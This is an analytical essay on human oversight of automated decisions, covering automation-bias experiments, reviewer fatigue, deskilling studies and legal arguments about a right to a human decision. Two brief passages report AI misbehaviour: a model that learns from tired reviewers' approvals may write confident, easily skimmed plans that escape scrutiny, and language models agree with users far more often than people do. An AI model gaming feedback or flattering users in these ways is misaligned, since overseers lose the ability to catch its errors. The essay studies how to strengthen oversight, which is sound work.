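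The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the child protection trial. It also found that people gained more from AI that explained its output, which seems to conflict with Green's evidence on explanations. Both findings can be true, because an explanation that makes people more likely to agree with the AI will raise their average score if the AI is usually right, but will also make them miss more of its errors.

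### Whether overseeing an agent wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and reports faster than anyone can examine them, so its user begins to approve them out of habit. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill to recognise mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions when it fails.

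Mitchell and colleagues add a problem specific to systems that learn from human feedback. A tired user might approve any plan that sounds confident. If the developer trains the model on that approval as a sign of quality, the model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans, which users then scrutinize even less. They present this as a possibility and report no new experiment.

There is stronger evidence that reviewers lose attention than that they lose skill. Within a single session, Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands, and a session is too short for them to have forgotten how to recognise one. A break might have been enough to restore their attention.

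Studies of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, have tested skill more directly, with conflicting results. In Poland, doctors working without AI found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. That study compared two periods and did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

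*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors in Norway, covering 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% after the researchers removed it. The rate for experienced doctors barely changed. After statistical adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest loss of skill, and it provides little evidence about the effects of using AI every day for ten years.

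One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while it works. This difference supports their argument about workload, but some users do seem to adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners, even though they approve fewer steps one by one.

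Mitchell and colleagues propose changes for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Applied to a caseworker who reviews benefit claims, their six groups of measures might look like this:

| Measure | What the caseworker's office could do |
|---|---|
| Friction | Have the caseworker record a decision before seeing the software's recommendation |
| Design of decisions | Present each claim as a whole, after software has checked the arithmetic |
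| Monitoring | Plant known errors, and watch for reviews that get faster while approvals stay constant |
| Training | Have the caseworker decide some claims without the software |
| Scheduling | Require breaks and rotate staff between tasks |
| Design of roles | Drop targets that reward quick approvals |

Several of these measures work even if the reviewer is too tired to notice their attention failing. But monitoring review times is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Staff who know that short reviews look suspicious can also leave a file open for longer without reading it.

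### When review works better

Experiments and usage data support some of the proposed remedies better than others. The case for giving reviewers fewer, larger decisions rests mostly on how often users reject plans and on the success of the child protection teams, who discussed each family together. Neither comparison isolates the effect of decision size. The teams, for example, also had a supervisor, several colleagues and information of their own.

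Several of the experiments show that AI output can sway reviewers, which is a reason to have them record a judgement before seeing it. Participants in the Washington hiring study chose evenly until they saw a biased recommendation. If they had recorded a choice first, they could still have changed it, but anyone checking the records would have seen how far the AI moved them. However, this method requires the reviewer to do the whole task, which removes most of the time the software saves. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people like systems less when the systems discourage reliance on AI. An office might therefore use the method only for refusals and a random sample of other cases.

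A warning about a particular case can help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT recommendations, with errors in three of six cases. Some doctors were also told ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a standard test and shown a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy, based on the judgement of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, although the true gain could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9.

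The ratings showed the doctors where to look, whereas the 20-hour course in the earlier trial could only teach them to be careful in general. But the ratings came from other models, and if all the models make the same mistake, a green light could make the doctor even less likely to catch it.

The hiring and banking professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and for guidance on when to override the AI. Feedback should help people learn which outputs to distrust, but the study did not test whether it does. Feedback is also hard to provide for many legal decisions. For example, a bank does not find out whether the people it refused a loan would have repaid it.

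Planted errors, such as invented files in a caseworker's queue, avoid that difficulty. Airports do this with security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should get a break, a different task or more training.

A few planted errors are not enough to measure one caseworker's detection rate precisely, however. If a caseworker catches 10 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be about 30% to 70%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, but reviewing 100 planted files at two a day takes ten working weeks. An office can get a useful figure much sooner by pooling the results of all its caseworkers, which would also show whether the fault lies in how it has organised the reviews.

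## Arguments for keeping human judgement, and the replies

The experiments make it hard to defend human review purely as a way of catching mistakes. But people also defend it on grounds of discretion, accountability, dignity, legitimacy and the right to be heard. The fullest case against these arguments is *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Huq considered whether people should have a right to a human decision when the state grants or refuses them a benefit or uses its power against them, and concluded that no argument supports such a right in general.

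### Catching mistakes

One argument for keeping human judgement is that machines make mistakes and people notice some of them, so decisions should be more accurate when a person reviews them. Many oversight policies depend on this argument. Green criticised these policies because people often fail to notice a machine's errors.

Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions, so whether review helps depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims, and a reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong decisions but also overturns 1% of the right ones. If the software gets 50 claims wrong, the reviewer corrects 20 and wrongly overturns nine or ten, which reduces the total number of errors. If the software gets only 10 wrong, the reviewer corrects four and wrongly overturns about ten, which increases the total.

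More generally, let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions the reviewer overturns. Review improves accuracy only if

d × e > f × (1 − e), which is the same as e > f / (d + f).

In the example, the reviewer helps only if the machine is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. A reviewer can therefore go from useful to harmful as the machine improves, without getting any worse at reviewing.

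Huq's best-known example of human judgement doing harm comes from US sentencing. Federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The example is weaker than it looks, because a different sentence isn't necessarily wrong and nobody had shown that the guidelines produced the right ones. Huq also gives more direct evidence that predictions of reoffending became less accurate when probation officers overrode the tools that made them.

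The argument still holds when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, as the child protection workers did. That supports human review of particular kinds of decision, once somebody has tested whether it helps, but not a general right to a human decision.

### Departing from the rules

Nobody who writes a general rule can foresee every case, so the rule will sometimes defeat its own purpose, and someone must be able to set it aside. Aristotle made this argument about law and said that a judge should decide such a case as the lawmaker would have if present. Suppose a benefit stops when a claimant misses two appointments, and a woman misses both because she is giving evidence at a trial. The rule is meant for people who don't cooperate, so it would be absurd to apply it to her.

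One reply is that software no longer has to follow crude rules. A learned system can weigh hundreds of facts about a claimant, and a language model can identify a good excuse in a claimant's letter. Another reply is that human discretion is uneven. Judges in Kentucky, for example, were harsher on Black defendants when overriding a bail recommendation.

Huq adds that lawmakers sometimes don't want exceptions. When they set a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, they deliberately exclude facts that would matter under an instruction to "drive reasonably". Under a fixed rule, a person with unusual circumstances may have nothing relevant to tell an official. Even a flexible standard tends to turn into more specific rules once officials have applied it thousands of times.

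Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, and that leaving out the rest changes the decision. A school that judges its teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, has in effect redefined good teaching. Language models have weakened this objection a little, since they can take in letters and testimony as well as numbers. But people must still decide what a good teacher is before they can test whether a system identifies good teachers.

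Huq accepts this. He would not use machines where there is no sound measure of what they are supposed to predict, where there is too little data, or where a decision has an ethical component. This is a large concession, because many court cases have an ethical component. He counts welfare among the fields that suit machines, but a benefits office has to decide partly moral questions, such as whether a claimant had a good enough reason to miss an appointment, as well as factual ones, such as whether her income exceeds the limit.

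Even if a system recognised exceptions as reliably as the best official, lawmakers would still have to decide whether it should have the authority to grant them. Software that can set aside the law in millions of cases has far more power than any one caseworker. A cautious legislature might let the software identify exceptions but have a person decide whether to grant them.

### Someone to answer for the decision

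In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to a problem with machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. A machine that learns may do things that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
3. It makes no sense to hold the machine itself responsible.
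4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied this to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have already surrendered. Its programmers could say they designed it to choose its own targets, and the commander could say nobody ordered this attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

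Having a person approve each decision does not always close the gap, because that person may be blamed for a system they could barely control. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Elish described this as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Uber's safety driver in Tempe is only a partial example because she had neglected her job, but prosecutors charged her and not the company.

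Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, describes two US bills. One, in California, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. The other would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version of the second bill also banned performance targets that might push workers to accept the model's recommendations. Dropping the ban makes the authority less useful, since a worker who misses a target by overriding the model may soon stop overriding it.

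The main reply to the accountability argument is that the law can hold the deployer liable even if no person reviews the system's decisions. Contracts made by trading software already bind the company using it, and the UK's new law on self-driving vehicles makes a company responsible for how they drive. The deployer chose to use the system, benefits from it and can buy insurance. Holding it liable compensates victims better than holding a single employee on a modest salary liable.

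Compensation doesn't settle who is to blame, the question that concerned Matthias and Sparrow. But people can be to blame for releasing a machine whose behaviour they know they can't predict, much as someone can be to blame for letting a dangerous dog run loose. If they took every reasonable precaution, there may be nobody to blame, but that also happens with human decisions, as when a careful doctor makes a reasonable choice that kills a patient.

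Liability is less effective against public bodies, because taxpayers pay the damages and the officials responsible may not suffer. This is a reason to name a senior official who controls the system, rather than a junior caseworker who approves its decisions, as the person who has to answer for it in public.

### Recognition as a person

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it were certain to be right. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka assumes that people subject to a life-changing decision deserve what Stephen Darwall called "recognition respect", the respect due to anyone as a moral agent. To show this respect, the decision-maker must understand what the decision means for a human life and take responsibility for it. Susienka argues that AI systems can't do this because they have no self-consciousness and don't share human vulnerability.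 She concludes that leaving such a decision to a machine degrades the person's dignity.

Her main examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to the people they judge or treat. A judge who reads out a sentence chosen by software hasn't "borne the moral weight" of it, in her phrase, even if the judge would have chosen the same one. To bear that weight, the judge has to endorse the sentence as right for this defendant.

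Susienka thinks that leaving harsh sentences to software harms decision-makers too, because they may stop asking whether the law is just. Judges who must impose such sentences themselves face the results and may come to doubt the law. She extends this argument to citizens in general, following the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies decay when people no longer feel responsible for their society.

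Huq replies that human decisions are often undignified. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may discuss a person's failings in public, rank that person within minutes and perhaps take a dislike to them. A machine that doesn't judge people like this might be less humiliating, especially for welfare claimants, who already face a lot of stigma. Law professor Cary Coglianese reviews Huq's article in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review) and agrees that overloaded bureaucracies already treat people coldly.

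This reply shows that a human decision doesn't guarantee respect, which doesn't refute Susienka's claim that respect is impossible without one. But it does make a right to a human decision much more expensive to put into practice, because the right means little unless the official has time to consider the case. A state could afford that for long prison sentences or the withdrawal of life-saving treatment, but hardly for every parking fine. Susienka defends the right only for some high-stakes decisions, and would let public debate determine which. She cites Huq as an advocate of such a right, although he argues against it.

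Lawyers also use "dignity" in a different sense, to mean a limit on what a state may do to people, whoever or whatever makes the decision. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane, because the law treated the passengers as objects. The defence minister would have given the order, so having a human decide didn't make the killing compatible with dignity.

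Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, such as people with the same postcode. She goes too far when she says that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". If nine in ten patients with certain symptoms have an infection, a doctor has good reason to suspect an infection in the next patient with those symptoms. Human officials also generalise from past cases.

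Huq discusses a more precise version of this objection, based on an example by the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past, looks at the screen and thinks it looks blue. If the screen wasn't blue, the owner was merely unlucky. The friend's mistake needs an explanation, such as poor eyesight, because the friend's belief, unlike the owner's, depends on what the screen was showing.

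The distinction matters most when the state blames someone for a past act. If 90% of drivers on a road break the speed limit, that is no reason to fine a particular driver, who would then have to pay even if they had slowed down. Huq argues that bail decisions and other predictions are different because statistics are a normal basis for prediction. In either case, the objection is to a kind of evidence, so it doesn't show that a person has to decide. An automated speed camera records what a particular driver did, and a human official can rely on a stereotype.

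### Public power and its author

Chesterman argues that public authorities need more than efficient results. A private company can hire someone because it likes the name Jared, for example, but a government shouldn't consider his name when he claims a benefit. Public authorities exercise power on everyone's behalf, so people need to be able to demand reasons from whoever exercises it and to remove them from office. Engineers can switch a machine off, but voters can't hold it to account in this way. On this argument, a state that leaves decisions about people's rights to a machine loses some of its claim to obedience, however good the decisions are.

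Chesterman compares this with hiring private soldiers. States did so openly for centuries, and a Swiss regiment first hired in 1502 still guards the Pope. Opinion turned against the practice in the nineteenth century, when conscript armies had become more efficient and people had begun to expect soldiers to fight for love of country. People are uneasy about private military companies today because they believe that anyone who uses lethal force should be legally, politically and morally accountable for it.

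States have tried two ways of controlling the practice. A 1989 treaty banned mercenaries, defined partly by their desire for private gain. Few states signed, and a soldier's motive was very hard to prove. The Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross developed in 2008, focuses on the hiring state. That state keeps its obligations under international law when it uses contractors, and it may not give them certain tasks. Chesterman calls such tasks "inherently governmental" and argues that a state may not transfer them to contractors, machines or anyone else.

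The comparison with mercenaries suggests that lawmakers can ask which powers the state is handing over and on what terms. They would not then need to decide whether a machine is truly autonomous, which could be as hard as proving a mercenary's motives. Accuracy isn't enough on this view, because a state that hires a private army hands over the use of force even if the army is disciplined and successful.

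The phrase "inherently governmental" doesn't identify which powers a state must keep. Almost everyone would include criminal verdicts and exclude tax reminders, but benefit refusals and visa decisions are harder to classify. Software also differs from contractors, who have their own interests and may disobey, although its supplier may want a bigger contract.

Huq replies that states often act without giving reasons, as when police stop people in the street, the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, or legislatures pass laws that change people's lives. He also argues that people supply the reasons for a machine's decisions in advance, when they choose its purpose, its data and the factors it may consider. Those choices are harder to manipulate afterwards than the reasons in a judgment. Voters can also still remove the minister who adopted the system.

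The examples of unexplained state action are weaker evidence than Huq suggests. People may reasonably expect more explanation for losing their income than for a court's refusal to hear an appeal, and Huq accepts for the sake of argument that coercive decisions might need reasons. His point about design is stronger. Accountability may be easier with a published set of rules, adopted by a minister who has to defend them, than with the unrecorded habits of a thousand officials. But ministerial responsibility doesn't always work, and under Australia's Robodebt scheme the unlawful debts continued for years despite it.

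Generative AI has made the question of reasons more difficult. AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025) discusses the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's worry about "reasons without human reason-givers". One of his examples is a plan to use AI in unemployment benefit cases in Nevada, with the promise of cutting the time for a decision from three hours to five minutes. If nobody works through the case in those five minutes, the written reasons aren't anyone's reasons for deciding it, even if an official signs them. They may still be useful, because a claimant can check them against the law and appeal.

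In *A Warm Body in the Loop* on Verfassungsblog, Schwemer and Koivisto ask what makes human intervention legitimate. They suspect that EU law rests on the assumption that people are more trustworthy than machines, and warn that this can protect bad practices just because humans carry them out. The legitimacy argument is stronger than an appeal to familiarity, since an official can explain a decision and lose their job over it.

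For routine decisions, it is probably enough for an identifiable official to adopt the system, publish its rules and answer for the results. That is harder to accept for criminal punishment, because the people who designed a sentencing program had reasons for their choices but never considered the individual defendant's case.

### Being heard

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check. A conscientious official looked into the result and found that the system had flagged her by mistake. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as the most powerful example against his own position. It supports the argument that people need a human to hear their side, because they often know facts about their own case that a machine lacks, and those facts make a difference only if someone listens and can change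 the decision.

Huq replies that appeals can add errors as well as remove them. The official can't easily tell people like Catherine Taylor from those Huq calls "Elizabeth Taylors", who were rightly refused but tell a convincing story. People with money and education may also be more likely to appeal, whether or not they are right. In a later Psyche essay, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents challenging low grades that their children deserved. If some succeed, the grades as a whole become less accurate.

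An invented example shows how this can happen. Software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 100 claimants wrongly refused, 30 appeal, as do 200 of the 900 rightly refused. The official decides 80% of appeals correctly, and so grants 24 claims that should succeed and 40 that should fail. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 116.

But the total gives every mistake equal weight. If wrongly refusing someone a home does twice as much harm as wrongly giving them one, correcting 24 refusals outweighs granting 40 undeserved claims. Huq is right that a mistaken grant can also harm others, by using up money that a needier person could have had. The answer therefore depends on the kind of decision, and on how well officials can check what people tell them.

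Huq also argues that correcting the system is better than correcting its decisions one at a time. If the software confuses people with similar names, repairing it helps everyone, including those who never appeal. This is true, but organisations often discover such faults through individual complaints. Repairs also take time, and Catherine Taylor would still have needed a home in the meantime.

Being heard may matter even if it doesn't change the result. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people are more willing to obey the law when they feel officials have treated them fairly, though more recent work has challenged this. Huq doubts that participation for its own sake justifies a right to a human decision. Many defendants find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and the law lets them speak for themselves only within strict rules.

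Experiments show that people tend to consider human decision-makers fairer, though not for every task. Min Kyung Lee found in 2018 that people thought algorithms and human managers were equally fair when assigning work or setting schedules, but algorithms were less fair when hiring or evaluating staff. In experiments Reuben Binns and colleagues published the same year, some participants felt it was unfair for an algorithm to make any important decision from past data.

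In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had participants read about legal proceedings before a human judge or an AI judge. On average, participants rated the proceedings before the human judge as fairer. The difference shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. In some comparisons, an AI judge with these features seemed about as fair as a human judge without them. Part of what people value in a human judge may be the hearing and a decision they can understand.

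These participants were judging imaginary cases, and someone facing prison might feel differently. Attitudes can also change with experience. eBay's automated system resolves over 60 million disputes a year, according to Chesterman, and Coglianese reports that customers who have used it are more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute. Huq expects that what now seems dehumanising may seem ordinary to the next generation. However, disputes over online sales are a poor guide to deportation cases. A charming machine could also make people feel fairly treated while ignoring what they told it.

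Language models can already process a person's account and generate sensible questions about it, so a machine could probably have corrected the mistake about Catherine Taylor. A machine is less suited to handling a complaint about its own rules. A claimant who argues that the software counts the wrong kind of income needs to reach someone outside the system who has the power to change it.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

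Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The tool should not rely on flawed data, should meet the usual standards of performance, and should respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. This is broader than the statistical meaning of calibration, which is that events given a 30% chance, for example, happen about 30% of the time. Regulators and courts would enforce the right mainly by testing the whole system rather than by having a person decide each case again.

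Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using software that was very effective at predicting which homes had dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city returned to human decisions in 2018 and found far fewer of the dangerous pipes. Choosing which pipes to dig up doesn't affect anyone's dignity, so there was little to offset the loss of accuracy. Coglianese goes further and suggests that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions that are better than human ones.

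People can't tell from their own case whether a machine is well calibrated, because testing this takes thousands of results and a claimant sees only one refusal. Huq argues that scattered individuals are poorly placed to use a right to a human decision against powerful institutions. They would have the same problem with his alternative unless a regulator or campaign group brought the case for them.

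The right Huq proposes also requires someone to choose between conflicting ideas of fairness. If one group of defendants reoffends more often than another, a risk score generally can't mean the same thing for both groups and also wrongly label the same share of each as dangerous. Huq recognises this conflict and accepts that machines are unsuited to ethical choices. People would therefore still have to make the most important judgement, though they could make it once for the whole system.

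Using a well-calibrated machine resolves only the arguments about accuracy and equal treatment. Susienka's objection applies even if the machine is always right, and Chesterman's is about who may exercise public power. Huq thinks these ideas are too vague or too dependent on circumstances to support a right. That is a reasonable objection to a right covering every decision, but less convincing for a murder trial.

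In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) similarly concludes that the existing right "has failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity. But his remedy is to involve people more, before, after and above the loop as well as in it. For example, workers might help decide whether an employer introduces a system, people affected could challenge its results, and a public body could supervise its use.

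### The people around the machine

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people than on how one person handles one machine, the case considered in most arguments about human review. She cites research showing that professionals in fields such as radiology and policing develop their expertise by dealing with others. If so, an official who oversees software well in one office may do it less well in another.

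Banks concentrates on three relationships. Professionals who use a system need colleagues who will question their judgement. They also need contact with the system's developers, who may not know how the work is really done, and with the people their decisions affect, who can tell them things that aren't in the data.

AI could weaken these relationships. A caseworker who gets a confident answer from software has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models agreed with their users 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Caseworkers who get used to software that agrees with them may find a colleague's criticism harder to accept.

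The child protection trial fits Banks's theory, since the workers decided as a team, but it didn't test the effect of their discussions separately. People in a group can also reinforce one another's mistakes. Banks doesn't test her theory herself. A regulator can also measure how long a review took much more easily than it can judge whether an office has a healthy culture.

The relational view still changes what an organisation might do about poor oversight. A benefits office that keeps finding errors its caseworkers missed could give them more training in the software, as an individual view would suggest. It could also have them discuss difficult refusals together, meet the developers every month and speak to claimants before refusing them. Khan points to union agreements as another way to secure proper human review, because they can reflect how people in a particular workplace use the technology.

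### Which arguments depend on accuracy

Suppose that machines became as accurate as the best officials in every kind of case, including unusual ones. The arguments for human judgement would then fare very differently:

| Argument | Would it survive? | What it would still support |
|---|---|---|
| Error | No | Testing the machines to make sure they stay accurate |
| Discretion | In part | A person with authority to set a rule aside |
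| Accountability | Yes | A named person who controls the system and answers for it |
| Dignity | Yes | A human decision in the gravest cases |
| Legitimacy | Yes | Removable officials who adopt the system, and some powers that only people may use |
| Being heard | In part | A way to challenge the machine's rules before someone outside it |

The arguments from accountability and legitimacy don't depend on accuracy, but they don't usually require a person to review each decision. Only the argument from dignity clearly does, except when the state punishes people or uses force, where legitimacy requires it too.

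Even when an argument for keeping human judgement doesn't depend on accuracy, acting on it can do more harm as machines improve. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 30 of every 1,000 disability claims and software wrongly refuses 10. Keeping the officials for the sake of dignity would deny 20 more people in every 1,000 the money they need to live on. Those people might reasonably say they would rather have the money than the recognition that comes with a human decision.

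One compromise is to let people choose whether a human decides their case. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 policy document with no legal force, proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". Claimants who wanted a human decision could then have one, and everyone else could receive the more accurate automated decision. This fits the dignity argument well, because the person whose dignity is at stake makes the choice, but it doesn't resolve the concerns about accountability or legitimacy. The public also has an interest in who controls the state's power, and one claimant can't waive that interest for everyone else.
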